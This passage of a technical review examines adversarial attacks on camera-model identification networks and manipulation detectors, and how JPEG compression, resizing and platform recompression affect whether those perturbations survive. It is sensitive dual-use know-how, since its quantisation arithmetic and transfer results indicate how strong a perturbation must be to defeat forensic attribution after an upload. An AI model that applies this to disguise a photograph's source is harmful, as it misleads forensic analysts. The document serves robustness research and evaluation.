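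For a block in which every pixel has a brightness of 130, the encoder subtracts 128, which leaves 2 everywhere. The lowest-frequency coefficient is then 8 × 2 = 16, and all the others are zero. At quality 75, the quantization step for this coefficient is 8, so 16 is stored as two steps. Adding 1 to every pixel raises the coefficient by 8 to 24, which is three steps, and the decoder returns a block of 131s. The perturbation survives intact, and would do so whatever the coefficient had been before, because it moves the coefficient by exactly one step.

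A checkerboard behaves differently. Suppose the attacker adds +1 and −1 to alternate pixels of the same block. The size of the change at each pixel is the same as before, and so is the PSNR. The lowest coefficient does not move, because the changes cancel. The highest coefficient receives

F(7, 7) = 1 / [4 sin²(π/16)] ≈ 6.6,

and 15 other coefficients share the remainder, none receiving more than 2.3. At quality 75, 6.6 is 0.13 of a step of 50 and rounds to zero. The other coefficients round to zero too, so the decoder returns the flat block of 130s with no sign of the attack.

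At quality 95, the quantization step is 10, so the coefficient of 6.6 is 0.66 of a step and rounds to one step. The decoder restores it as 10, so the perturbation is stronger than the one the attacker added, but distorted. Pixels in the middle of the block alternate by about 2.4 grey levels, while those at the corners change by less than 0.1, which the final rounding removes.

A coefficient that starts at zero survives only if the perturbation moves it by at least half a step. This gives the weakest checkerboard that an attacker could use on a flat block:

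| JPEG quality | Step, lowest coefficient | Step, highest coefficient | Weakest checkerboard kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 2 | 10 | ±1 grey level |
| 90 | 3 | 20 | ±2 |
| 75 | 8 | 50 | ±4 |
| 50 | 16 | 99 | ±8 |

Fine colour patterns survive compression less well than fine brightness patterns. At quality 75, the quantization step for the fifth coefficient in the table's first row is 12 for brightness and 50 for colour. When colour is stored at half resolution, each colour block also covers 16 by 16 pixels of the photograph.

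*Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports that quantisation generally weakens the high-frequency parts of a perturbation but leaves the low-frequency parts. This is a problem for an attacker targeting camera-model identification, because many classifiers begin with a high-pass filter or a constrained layer. Adding 1 to every pixel raises the central pixel and the layer's prediction of it equally, so the output does not change. If the layer averages the four nearest neighbours, a checkerboard of ±1 changes its output by 2. At quality 75, JPEG keeps the uniform shift and erases the checkerboard. An attacker would need a perturbation coarse enough to survive quantisation but fine enough to affect the classifier.

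JPEG compression can damage a small perturbation even at the highest quality setting. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) tested JPEG as a defence for networks that recognise small objects and traffic signs. On uncompressed images, it reports the steepest fall in the attacks' success at quality 100, where every quantisation step is 1. Perturbations designed to be as small as possible were easy to remove. Part of the effect may come from rounding pixel values to whole grey levels and averaging the colours, since both can happen at any quality. Lowering the quality helped the defence further up to a point, after which errors increased again, probably because the compression itself distorted the images.

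### When the original coefficient is not near zero

In a block of grass or brickwork, the coefficients are large even before the attack. Suppose a coefficient is 60 and the step is 50, so the coefficient is 1.2 steps and rounds to one. Adding 6.6 makes it 1.33 steps, which also rounds to one, so the perturbation is lost. If the coefficient were 70, or 1.4 steps, adding 6.6 would make it 1.53 steps, which rounds to two. The perturbation of 6.6 would then raise the decoded coefficient by 50, from 50 to 100.

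Let d be the perturbation's contribution and Q the step, with d smaller than Q. If the original coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between two multiples of Q, the probability of a jump is d/Q. Each jump has size Q, so

average change = (d/Q) × Q = d.

With d = 6.6 and Q = 50, about 13% of the blocks change by 50 and the rest do not change. The average change over many blocks is still about 6.6, so the perturbation keeps its full strength on average. The detail in the scene has the same effect here as the random noise that engineers sometimes add before rounding. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) adds such noise to turn a hard threshold into a gradual probability.

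How useful this is to an attacker depends on how large an area the classifier examines. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels has only 16 blocks and would contain about two jumps on average, though about one patch in ten would contain none. A patch of 256 by 256 pixels has 1,024 blocks and about 135 jumps, so the total is much more predictable. A classifier that adds up weak evidence over a large area could still respond to the attack, although the jumps also add a lot of noise.

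The calculation assumes that coefficients spread over several quantization steps, which is realistic for low frequencies and strong textures. At high frequencies, most coefficients are small, and the encoder sets them to zero with or without the attack. According to *La vie secrète des images JPEG* (2024), the number of zeros in a block depends on the compression quality and the image content. A fine perturbation should therefore survive compression better in foliage than in a clear sky. JPEG would remove it most thoroughly from images like the cloudy skies and white screens in Güera and colleagues' experiment.

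Most cameras save JPEGs, so the coefficients of a typical photograph already lie very close to whole multiples of their quantization steps. If the photograph is perturbed and then compressed again with the same table and block positions, any change smaller than half a step disappears, even where the coefficient is large. For example, a coefficient of 100 that has become 106.6 goes back to 100.

### Resizing and a shifted block grid

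Cropping can undo that alignment. JPEG starts its blocks at the top left corner, so if someone removes three columns from the left edge, the new blocks straddle the old ones. The blocks stay aligned only if the crop moves that corner by a multiple of eight pixels in each direction (or sixteen for colour at half resolution). After any other crop, the coefficients are no longer multiples of their quantization steps, and small contributions can again survive by occasionally making a coefficient round to a different multiple.

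Shifting the block grid also redistributes the perturbation among the coefficients. For example, an attacker might add 1 to every pixel in one column of blocks, subtract 1 in the next, and continue across the image. At quality 75, each block's lowest coefficient changes by exactly one step, so the whole pattern survives. If the grid is shifted four pixels sideways, each new block is half +1 and half −1, which leaves its lowest coefficient unchanged. The next horizontal coefficient changes by 7.2, and three finer ones change by 2.5, 1.7 and 1.4. If all four were near zero before, the first rounds to one step of 6 and the others round to zero, so the pattern keeps a little over half its original energy. A checkerboard looks the same on any grid apart from its sign, so shifting the blocks neither helps nor harms it.

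Resizing acts on the pixels before any new compression. Halving an image's width and height by averaging each 2×2 block of pixels completely removes a checkerboard perturbation and leaves a uniform shift unchanged. If the perturbation's signs vary at random from pixel to pixel, averaging halves its RMS size, so a one-level perturbation shrinks to half a level before the result is rounded to whole grey levels.

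Enlarging an image makes every pattern coarser, which could help a perturbation survive because JPEG rounds coarser detail in smaller steps. If software doubles an image's width and height by repeating each pixel, a checkerboard of ±2 grey levels survives quality 75 on a flat block, instead of the ±4 needed without enlargement. But most software blends neighbouring pixels. Bilinear interpolation, a common method, cuts the checkerboard's amplitude to a quarter at this scale, which more than cancels the advantage.

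### A 2016 measurement on an object classifier

Researchers measured JPEG's effect on gradient attacks in object recognition before anyone used such attacks against a camera classifier. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) used OverFeat, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They applied FGSM to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with steps of 1, 5 and 10 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, then compressed the attacked images at quality 75. The network's accuracy without an attack was 58%.

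| FGSM step | Accuracy after attack | After attack and JPEG | Share of lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

In one example, the network classified a photograph as an agama, a kind of lizard, with 99% probability. The weakest attack changed the classification to "rock crab" with 93% probability, and compression changed it back to "agama" with 96%.

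Dziugaite and colleagues wrote that they did not yet understand why JPEG reversed small perturbations, and suggested examining the cosine transform of the attacked images. The quantisation table offers a partial explanation. A brightness pattern with random signs and size ε adds an RMS of ε to each of the 64 coefficients. The smallest brightness step at quality 75 is 5, so at ε = 1 the typical change is less than half a step for every coefficient. It exceeds half a step for 13 coefficients at ε = 5 and for 23 at ε = 10. FGSM's signs are not random, so this is only a rough guide, but it fits the decline in the table.

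They also checked whether any disturbance of the same size would restore accuracy. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each weakly attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the attacked image. Accuracy fell from 23% to 7%, whereas JPEG itself had raised it to 48%. The recovery therefore depended on where JPEG made its changes, not just on their size.

An object classifier can recover when JPEG compression removes the attack, because the shape of a lizard, for example, is still clear at quality 75. A camera classifier may not recover, because the same compression can also remove the camera trace.

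## What social-media recompression does to the classifier

Compression can remove the camera trace, so a classifier can misidentify the camera even when nobody has attacked the photograph. Suppose researchers attack some photographs, compress them and find that the classifier gets 60% of them wrong. To tell how much of that is due to the attack, they need to compress the unattacked versions with the same JPEG quality and resizing, then count the errors again.

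### What platforms do to an upload

For *A Classification Engine for Image Ballistics of Social Data* (2016), Giudice, Paratore and colleagues passed photographs from eight devices through ten websites and messaging services and compared the downloaded files with the originals. Most services shrank any picture whose longest side exceeded a limit. The table gives the findings for eight of the ten services.

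| Service in 2016 | Limit on longest side, in pixels | When it recompresses | Camera metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 960 (low quality) or 2,048 (high) | always | removes |
| Twitter | 2,048 | always | removes |
| WhatsApp | 1,600 | always | removes |
| Instagram | 1,080 | always | removes |
| Telegram | 2,560 | always | removes |
| Google+ | 2,048 | only above the limit | keeps |
| Tinypic | 1,600 | only above the limit | keeps |
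| Imgur | none | only files over 5.45 MB | removes |

The five services that recompressed every picture also removed its metadata, so an analyst examining pictures from those platforms has only the recompressed pixels to work from.

These settings change. Twitter's limit rose from 1,024 to 2,048 pixels while Giudice and colleagues were running their tests. The processing also depended on whether the picture came from a web browser, an iPhone app or an Android app. The WhatsApp copies in the VISION dataset came through the phone app because the desktop version did not compress pictures at the time.

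The deepfake-detection paper *ODDN* (2024) draws on work from 2021 to list four stages in Facebook's processing: conversion to pixel values, resizing above 2,048 pixels, an enhancement filter, and JPEG compression at a quality that depends on the picture's content. For *TrueFake* (2025), researchers shared 60,000 images on each of Facebook, X and Telegram. Telegram always used JPEG quality 85 and X's settings were also consistent, but Facebook varied the quality and altered the pictures most. Telegram's copies had an average PSNR of 37.1 dB, which corresponds to an RMS change of about 3.6 grey levels, almost three times the 1.3 levels that Güera and colleagues considered the best compromise for their attack.

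No single quality setting represents social media as a whole. Cozzolino and colleagues give 70 to 75 as typical, well below Telegram's 85. *So-Fake* (2025) reports noticeably different estimated qualities across X, Instagram, Reddit, Bluesky and Tumblr. The estimates are uncertain because, as Giudice and colleagues point out, a quality number can be calculated from a quantisation table in more than one way.

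Resizing can damage the camera trace before compression begins. One phone in the 2016 tests took pictures 4,208 pixels wide, which WhatsApp's limit would have reduced to 1,600, or 38% of the original width. The finest pattern that the smaller picture can hold repeats every two of its own pixels, or about every five original pixels. The colour filter array repeats every two original pixels, so the regularities that demosaicing leaves at that scale disappear. If the software shrinks the picture without smoothing it first, they may instead reappear as a coarser pattern that was absent from the classifier's training data.

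### Accuracy at fixed JPEG qualities

*Camera Trace Erasing* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of JPEG compression alone, without resizing. The team set aside 550 photographs from the 2018 IEEE challenge set, 55 from each of the ten cameras, and tested two deep networks, ResNet50 and DenseNet201. Each network classified a photograph by majority vote over four random patches of 224 by 224 pixels. The accuracies below are averages over ten repetitions with different patches.

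Chen and colleagues also tested a gradient attack based on FGSM at two strengths, without compressing the photographs afterwards. The second column gives the average absolute change per pixel value.

| Treatment | Average change in grey levels | ResNet50 | DenseNet201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| JPEG quality 50 | 2.9 | 91.3% | 86.6% |
| JPEG quality 40 | 3.2 | 77.0% | 75.3% |
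| JPEG quality 30 | 3.6 | 56.3% | 58.4% |
| Gradient attack, strength 1 | 1.0 | 45.5% | 55.5% |
| Gradient attack, strength 2 | 2.0 | 21.1% | 32.7% |

The weaker attack changed the pixels about a third as much as JPEG at quality 50 did, but it lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 54 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for JPEG. The stronger attack and a light Gaussian blur changed the photographs by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.2 grey levels, but ResNet50's accuracy was 21.1% after the attack and 90.2% after the blur.

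The direction of a change therefore matters much more than its size, just as an FGSM step shifts a score far more than random noise of the same size. JPEG's rounding does not depend on the classifier. Even among the JPEG results, size predicts the loss of accuracy poorly. Between quality 50 and quality 30, the average change grew by only a quarter, while ResNet50's loss of accuracy grew fivefold.

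Chen and colleagues do not specify which network supplied the gradient, so it is unclear whether both columns show white-box results. ResNet50's accuracy under attack is lower, which could mean that the perturbation was computed on ResNet50 and transferred to DenseNet201, or that ResNet50 is easier to attack.

An accuracy of 91.3% at quality 50 is surprisingly high for a network that depends on faint traces, but training may explain it. Chen and colleagues took their classifiers from Kuzin and colleagues, who had randomly altered their training images with JPEG compression at qualities from 70 to 90, resizing by factors from 0.5 to 2, and small gamma corrections. Kuzin and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high as long as the test images fell within these ranges. If Chen and colleagues trained their networks the same way, quality 50 was moderately outside the training range and quality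 30 was far outside it.

### Accuracy on copies from real platforms

A network trained only on original photographs does far worse. For *The Forchheim Image Database for Camera Identification in the Wild*, Hadwiger and Riess (2020) photographed the same 143 scenes in and around a German town with 27 phones of 25 models. They shared every picture by hand through the Facebook, Instagram, Telegram, Twitter and WhatsApp apps and downloaded the copies, which gave them 23,106 images in all. They used Facebook's default quality setting, the lower of two. Instagram cropped each picture to a central square, which also removed much of the vignetting.

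Hadwiger and Riess's best classifier was EfficientNet-B5, a large general-purpose network. It examined patches of 64 by 64 pixels and combined its predictions over the whole photograph. They trained it on 97 scenes and tested it on 28 others, which gave 700 test photographs in each version. The table shows its accuracy after three kinds of training. Guessing among the 25 camera models would give 4%.

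| Test photographs | Trained on originals | Trained on artificially degraded originals | Trained on the same platform's copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 99.1% | 98.0% | – |
| Facebook | 4.6% | 51.1% | 71.4% |
| Instagram | 5.6% | 67.5% | 84.0% |
| Telegram | 5.3% | 73.1% | 86.2% |
| Twitter | 9.8% | 93.2% | 97.7% |
| WhatsApp | 6.8% | 72.9% | 90.4% |

The network trained on originals classified originals almost perfectly, but its accuracy on everything else was close to chance. An untargeted attack would therefore appear to succeed on more than 90% of the platform copies even with zero perturbation.

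Resizing and JPEG compression alone can produce most of this loss. When Hadwiger and Riess themselves halved the size of the test images and compressed them at quality 75, the network's accuracy on single patches fell from 96.3% on the originals to 7.6%. RemNet, the network by Rafi and colleagues that learns what to subtract from an image, scored 5.1% on the same degraded patches.

### Training on compressed copies

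The usual remedy is to train on images degraded in the ways the classifier is likely to encounter. For the middle column of the table, Hadwiger and Riess resized nine out of ten training patches by a random factor between a quarter and four, and compressed nine out of ten at a random quality between 10 and 100. About one patch in a hundred underwent neither. The training data included no platform copies, yet the network's accuracy rose to between 51.1% and 93.2%.

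In gaining this robustness, EfficientNet lost about one percentage point of accuracy on originals. RemNet's accuracy on originals fell further, from 99.1% to 90.6%, and it reached only 36.0% on Facebook copies and 74.2% on Twitter copies. Hadwiger and Riess suggest that a network needs more capacity to learn the traces in degraded images as well as those in clean ones.

Results from a smaller, older network, the 2016 design by Tuama and colleagues, fit that explanation. It had identified 74.1% of patches in the ordinary test. When Cozzolino and colleagues retrained their four camera classifiers on images at several JPEG qualities, its accuracy stayed below 50%, and they left it out of their compression experiments. If a classifier is already wrong about most unattacked images, it is hard to tell which errors an attack caused.

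Milder degradation may not harm the classifier. Rafi and colleagues added gamma-corrected copies and copies at JPEG qualities 70, 80 and 90 to their training set of Dresden photographs, and this improved all but one of the networks they compared.

Training on a platform's own copies gives the best accuracy on that platform but often does not help on others. The network trained on Instagram copies identified 84.0% of Instagram pictures, but only 14.0% of those from Telegram or Twitter and 9.4% of the originals. In a further test on VISION, a network trained on Facebook's high-quality copies identified 95.4% of such copies but only 39.9% of Facebook's low-quality ones, so a platform could make a specialised classifier obsolete by changing its settings. An analyst who does not know where a picture has been will usually do better with the network trained on artificial degradation.

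Testing on VISION can also make accuracy on compressed pictures look better than it should, because photographs from a single phone often show similar scenes and a random split puts near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. Hadwiger and Riess compared a random split with a split by the time each picture was taken, which separates most of the near-duplicates.

| VISION test photographs | Random division | Division by time |
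|---|---|---|
| Originals | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| Facebook, high quality | 88.4% | 70.5% |
| Facebook, low quality | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| WhatsApp | 92.4% | 72.4% |

These figures are for EfficientNet trained with artificial degradation. Scenes remain easy to recognise after compression at ordinary qualities, so a network that has partly learned the scenes can stay accurate after the camera trace has faded. The random division follows the evaluation protocol of Marra, Gragnaniello and Verdoliva's 2018 study of attacks, so scene recognition may also have helped the classifiers in that study.

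### Evaluations from 2025

Newer classifiers are not always tested separately on recompressed images. Elharrouss and colleagues report a single accuracy, 94.30%, for their vision transformer on VISION. They used 35,000 images, while VISION contains only 11,732 originals, so their set probably included many of the Facebook and WhatsApp copies. If so, the overall figure is encouraging, but it does not show how the network performed on each kind of copy. They also chose the test images at random, so different copies of one photograph may have ended up in both the training and test sets. They acknowledge that the model may struggle with low-quality images.

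Ozaman (2025), in *Evaluating Deep Learning and Traditional Approaches Used in Source Camera Identification*, compared three methods on four recent phones but tested no recompressed images. A classifier based on statistics of the JPEG frequency coefficients reached 90%, one based on PRNU 71%, and a small CNN 29%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 21 photographs. Two of the phones saved JPEG files and the two iPhones saved HEIC, a different compressed format, so the most accurate method could separate the two groups partly by their compression. A platform that re-saves every image with its own JPEG settings would weaken that clue. The CNN received whole photographs shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, a far more severe reduction than any platform applies, which may partly explain its poor result.

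*Using Wavelet Domain Fingerprints to Improve Source Camera Identification* (2025) tested a PRNU method on Dresden images recompressed at qualities 70, 85 and 95. It reports that performance fell but that the method still worked under moderate compression.

### Counting only the errors an attack causes

With the right baseline, the effect of an attack is simple to calculate. Let A be the classifier's accuracy on compressed photographs without an attack, and B its accuracy on the same photographs when the attacker perturbs them before the same compression. The net share of correct answers that the attack removes is

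(A − B) / A.

For example, suppose ResNet50 correctly identified the camera model for 50% of a set of attacked photographs, whether they were compressed at quality 50 or quality 30. The raw error rate would be 50% in both cases. At quality 50, where Chen and colleagues measured an unattacked accuracy of 91.3%, the attack would have removed 45% of the correct answers. At quality 30, where the unattacked accuracy was 56.3%, it would have removed only 11%.

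The baseline for a targeted attack is how often the classifier already attributes compressed photographs from other cameras to the target. It has to be measured separately for each target, because a failing classifier may not spread its errors evenly. With no attack, Ozaman's CNN attributed every iPhone 17 Pro picture to the iPhone 13 Pro Max, along with 83% of pictures from a Xiaomi phone and 80% from a Samsung. An attacker who chose the iPhone 13 Pro Max as the target would therefore seem to succeed most of the time without changing a pixel, whereas the baseline for the Xiaomi would be zero.

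## Gradient attacks after compression, against known and unknown classifiers

Güera and colleagues tested their attacks only on a network they had, and without compressing the images. Marra and colleagues attacked several networks by several methods, using photographs from 29 camera models. They tested original images and images compressed as JPEGs to simulate sharing on a social network. They also compared an attacker who knew the whole network with one who had only its training photographs.

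The second attacker has to train a new network on those photographs and rely on the attack transferring to the analyst's classifier. Assuming the attacker has the training photographs is still generous, because an analyst has no reason to publish them.

### Four networks trained on the same photographs

*Adversarial Examples in Image Forensics* (2022), a book chapter by Barni and co-authors, reprints Marra and colleagues' results for FGSM, the single-step gradient attack. The results cover four networks trained on the VISION dataset: a shallow CNN by Bondi and colleagues, DenseNets with 40 and 121 layers, and Xception. Each network supplied the gradient for one set of attacked images, and all four classified every set. The table shows how often the networks still identified the correct camera.

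| Network under attack | No attack | Gradient from shallow CNN | From DenseNet-40 | From DenseNet-121 | From Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow CNN | 80.8% | **2.2%** | 40.9% | 42.1% | 42.5% |
| DenseNet-40 | 88.0% | 37.2% | **3.9%** | 37.1% | 53.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.9% | 62.8% | 60.6% | **4.7%** | 44.4% |
| Xception | 95.2% | 68.2% | 79.8% | 57.2% | **2.6%** |

The white-box results, in bold, are close to the 3.4% accuracy that guessing among 29 models would give. When the gradient came from another network, accuracy stayed between 37% and 80%.

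The networks made some errors without any attack, so the net share of correct answers removed is a better measure of the damage. It was at least 95% when the attacker had the target network and between 16% and 58% when the gradient came from another network. Barni and colleagues summarise the same study as showing that transferred attacks succeed in at most 40% of cases. But six of the twelve transferred FGSM attacks removed more than 40% of the correct answers, so the summary may refer to a different attack in the study.

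Attacks did not transfer much more easily between similar architectures. DenseNet-40's accuracy was almost the same whether the gradient came from DenseNet-121, which shares its design, or from the shallow CNN. Transfer also differed by direction. Perturbations from DenseNet-40 left Xception at 79.8% accuracy, while those from Xception reduced DenseNet-40 to 53.4%.

Scene recognition may account for some of the transfer, since the study's random split of VISION left near-duplicate scenes in the training and test sets. If two networks have both partly learned to recognize the scenes, an attack can disrupt the scene cues that both use.

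### Two results after compression

Compression appears to have stopped the attack. Cozzolino and colleagues summarise the finding as the attack working only on uncompressed images, because compression artefacts hide the perturbation in realistic conditions. They credit this finding to both Marra and colleagues and Güera and colleagues, but Güera and colleagues did not compress their images, so the evidence must come from Marra and colleagues. "Uncompressed" here means not compressed again after the attack, since the original VISION photographs are already JPEG files.

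Cozzolino and colleagues' own experiments seem to contradict this. They attacked the four classifiers they had trained on the ten cameras of the 2018 challenge. They tried to make the classifiers attribute each of 10,000 synthetic images to five different cameras in turn, which gave 50,000 attacked images. They set every attack to a PSNR of about 31 dB, then compressed the results with the target camera's quantisation table. When PGD used the gradient of the network under attack, it still succeeded on 96.8% of images against Bondi and colleagues' network and on 98.2% against Xception.

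The table compares the targeted success rates of PGD and three other attacks after compression, with white-box results in bold. Without an attack, the average rate would be 10%. A translation-invariant version of FGSM takes many steps, computes the gradient over shifted copies of the image, and carries over part of the direction from earlier steps (momentum). Generative adversarial perturbation (GAP) trains a second network to produce perturbations that fool a known classifier. Adv-Cam-Id also trains such a network, but one designed specifically for camera classifiers.

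| Attack | Network supplying the gradient | Tuama | Bondi | Xception | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Bondi | 1.0% | **96.8%** | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| PGD | Xception | 24.7% | 6.7% | **98.2%** | 0.2% |
| Translation-invariant FGSM | Bondi | 31.2% | **31.7%** | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Translation-invariant FGSM | Xception | 35.1% | 3.2% | **87.9%** | 6.5% |
| GAP | Bondi | 20.7% | **67.4%** | 3.1% | 22.4% |
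| GAP | Xception | 5.4% | 0.6% | **96.4%** | 5.5% |
| Adv-Cam-Id | Bondi | 24.1% | **89.5%** | 54.5% | 58.8% |
| Adv-Cam-Id | Xception | 37.6% | 37.2% | **97.5%** | 43.3% |

White-box PGD also succeeded on another 20,000 attacked images from two image generators that were not used to train any of the attacks. Its success rate was 97.5% against Bondi and colleagues' network and 98.5% against Xception.

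### Strength and quantisation

The two findings are compatible because the amount of rounding in compression varies widely, and a large perturbation survives rounding that would erase a small one. PGD changed the synthetic images by an RMS of 7.2 grey levels with Bondi and colleagues' network and 5.4 with Xception. The step that Güera and colleagues considered the best compromise was about 1.3 grey levels.

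To show how much this matters, the next table gives a rough count of how many of the 64 coefficients in a block typically change by more than half a quantisation step, which is enough for the change to survive even where the original coefficient is zero. The count assumes that the perturbation is a brightness pattern with random signs and that the encoder uses the standard JPEG quantisation table.

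| RMS change in grey levels | Coefficients at quality 95 | Coefficients at quality 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 19 | 0 |
| 5.4 | 59 | 14 |
| 7.2 | 64 | 20 |

A perturbation of 7.2 grey levels would therefore survive compression at quality 95 almost undamaged. One of 1.3 would lose most of its fine detail at quality 95, and nearly everything in smooth areas at quality 75. The counts would differ for a real gradient attack, because its signs are not random and part of its change is in colour.

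Cozzolino and colleagues do not give the quality settings for their five cameras' tables, but cameras often compress lightly. Barni and colleagues, for example, drew about 2,000 photographs from VISION, all from devices whose JPEG quality exceeded 97. Cozzolino and colleagues estimate that social networks typically use 70 to 75. An image saved once with a camera's table has therefore been rounded much less than one uploaded to a social network.

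The target camera's table could even help the attacker, because the classifier may have learned the rounding it produces as part of that camera's trace. But this can't explain much of PGD's success, because the images from every attack in the comparison were compressed the same way, and most attacks failed on the networks they had not used.

The starting images also differed. After compression removes a perturbation from a photograph, the true camera trace may remain, and the classifier can identify the correct camera again. A synthetic image has no camera trace, so there is less evidence competing with a weakened perturbation.

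These differences leave open whether PGD at 31 dB would fool a known camera classifier after a social network had recompressed the image. Cozzolino and colleagues varied the JPEG quality only for their own method. The nearest evidence comes from object recognition, where JPEG compression at quality 75 restored less than a third of the accuracy lost to the stronger FGSM attacks that Dziugaite and colleagues tested. Large perturbations may therefore survive an upload when the attacker has the classifier. Marra and colleagues' result and the arithmetic of quantisation both suggest that small ones would not.

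### Why a perturbation can miss another network

In Cozzolino and colleagues' comparison, the choice of network affected the attacks' success far more than compression did. The same compressed images fooled Bondi and colleagues' network 96.8% of the time and Xception 0.0% of the time. Five of PGD's six transferred success rates were below the 10% an attacker could expect without doing anything.

A rate below chance means that the perturbation did affect the other network but moved its answer away from the target. Two linear classifiers show how this can happen. In the earlier linear example, every weight was +0.01 or −0.01, and an FGSM step of 0.005 shifted the score by 0.15. Now suppose that an analyst uses a second classifier with weights of the same size but different signs. Each input that the attacker moves raises the second score if the two weights have the same sign and lowers it if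 they do not. If the signs agree on a share p of the inputs, then

change in the second score = 0.15 × (2p − 1).

With 60% agreement, the second score rises by 0.03, which is a fifth of the white-box effect but ten times the typical effect of random noise of the same size. With 50% agreement, the score does not change. With 40%, it falls by 0.03, so the attack makes the target less likely.

If agreement is 60%, the attacker can compensate with a step five times larger, which raises the change per value from 1.3 to 6.4 grey levels and lowers the PSNR from 46 to 32 dB. At 50% agreement or below, a larger step does not help. Real networks are nonlinear and have more than two classes, but how closely the two gradients align still matters.

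Camera classifiers can easily have different gradients, because they may rely on different traces. Suppose two cameras differ both in how they interpolate colours and in their quantisation tables. One network may learn to tell them apart by the interpolation and another by the tables, and both may be almost perfectly accurate. A perturbation that disguises the interpolation then leaves intact the traces the second network uses. Object-recognition networks have less freedom in which features they use, since they all have to respond to the visible shape of a dog or a car.

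### Any wrong camera, or a chosen one

Andrews and colleagues tested gradient attacks on many more unknown networks. Their attacker trained a classifier on six camera models from the Dresden dataset. The analyst trained networks on photographs from other devices, covering either the same six models or those six plus six more. Each network used one of four architectures, with either one of five methods for bringing out fine detail or none. Without an attack, these networks averaged 99.5% accuracy on 512-by-512-pixel test images.

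Andrews and colleagues aimed every attack at a chosen camera. They measured how often the network classified an image as coming from that camera, and how often it chose any wrong camera. They set FGSM and PGD to about 35 dB, and used DDN to search for the smallest change that would fool the attacker's own classifier. Each pair of figures below gives the two rates in that order, averaged over the six ways of preparing the image.

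| Analyst's network | Cameras known to it | FGSM | PGD | DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6 | 16.2% / 71.3% | 23.4% / 73.8% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 4.6% / 91.4% | 3.2% / 89.5% | 0.1% / 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 6 | 17.1% / 79.4% | 20.0% / 76.7% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 12 | 5.8% / 91.2% | 4.8% / 91.7% | 0.1% / 2.1% |
| DenseNet-100 | 6 | 17.2% / 78.7% | 21.4% / 73.6% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
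| DenseNet-100 | 12 | 4.0% / 93.7% | 3.7% / 92.9% | 0.0% / 0.1% |
| VGG-16 | 6 | 17.8% / 82.6% | 20.4% / 79.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| VGG-16 | 12 | 5.8% / 91.5% | 3.8% / 91.5% | 0.0% / 0.1% |

FGSM and PGD made the twelve-camera networks misidentify the camera in about 90% of cases, but made them output the attacker's target camera in only about 3% to 6% of cases.

Under FGSM, ResNet-18 attributed images to the chosen camera in 4.6% of cases, below the 8.3% expected if its wrong answers had been spread evenly over the other eleven cameras. The attacker's classifier had not been trained on six of the cameras, so its gradient contained no information about how to avoid them, and many of the wrong answers may have been for those six.

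This is especially clear with one preparation method, a wavelet-based Wiener denoising filter. The attacker's classifier partly relied on a noise residual that imitated this filter. When the analyst's ResNet-18, which shared the attacker's architecture, used the same filter and covered the same six cameras, PGD made it identify the chosen camera 58.3% of the time, far above PGD's average. When the analyst's classifier kept that architecture and filter but covered twelve cameras, including those six, PGD caused an error on every image but never produced the chosen camera.

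The error rates near 90% are much higher than the 20% to 63% in Marra and colleagues' transfer tests. The size of the perturbation may explain part of the gap. At 35 dB, the RMS change is 4.5 grey levels, and a perturbation of that size could disrupt a camera trace whatever direction it takes. Andrews and colleagues report no test with random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the damage depended on the gradient. Because they also describe no compression after the attack, the 90% figure applies to images that reach the analyst as the attacker made them.

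Photographs from the six cameras that the attacker did not know gave similar results. With twelve cameras to choose from, the analyst's networks attributed 3% to 7% of the photographs to the attacker's target camera and misclassified 76% to 85% overall. When the analyst's network had not been trained on the true camera either, DDN reached the target camera more often, about 18% of the time. This is close to the 16.7% expected from guessing, because that network must assign every photograph to one of only six cameras.

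### Perturbations that stop at the boundary

DDN's rates are near zero because it is designed to move the image only just across the boundary between two answers in one network. If another network's boundary is in a slightly different place, the image remains on the correct side. In the linear example with 60% agreement, an attack that moved the first score just far enough would move the second only a fifth as far.

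Barni and colleagues tested how much extra strength helps, using detectors of image manipulation instead of camera classifiers. The detectors decided whether someone had applied a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, or had shrunk the image to 80% of its size. The attacker's detector had a constrained first layer, while the other design was deeper and unconstrained. The researchers trained the detectors on the VISION collection and on uncompressed photographs by three cameras from the RAISE collection.

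They attacked 500 patches with repeated FGSM steps, stopping once the attacker's detector gave the wrong answer. The weak version searched in increments of 0.26 grey levels and left a PSNR between 58 and 60 dB. The strong version used increments of 2.6 levels and left a PSNR of about 40 dB. Both almost always fooled the attacker's own detector. Barni's chapter gives these success rates against the other detector.

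| What differed between the detectors | Median filter, weak | Median filter, strong | Resizing, weak | Resizing, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs, RAISE to VISION | 4.5% | 84.5% | 4.9% | 69.2% |
| Training photographs, VISION to RAISE | 7.7% | 94.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Architecture | 18.1% | 82.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Both, VISION to RAISE | 0.8% | 79.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

For median filtering, making the step ten times larger raised success rates from almost zero to around 80% or more. For resizing, it helped in only one of four cases. These results resemble the two cases in the linear example, where a larger step can compensate if the two classifiers partly agree but doesn't help if they don't agree at all.

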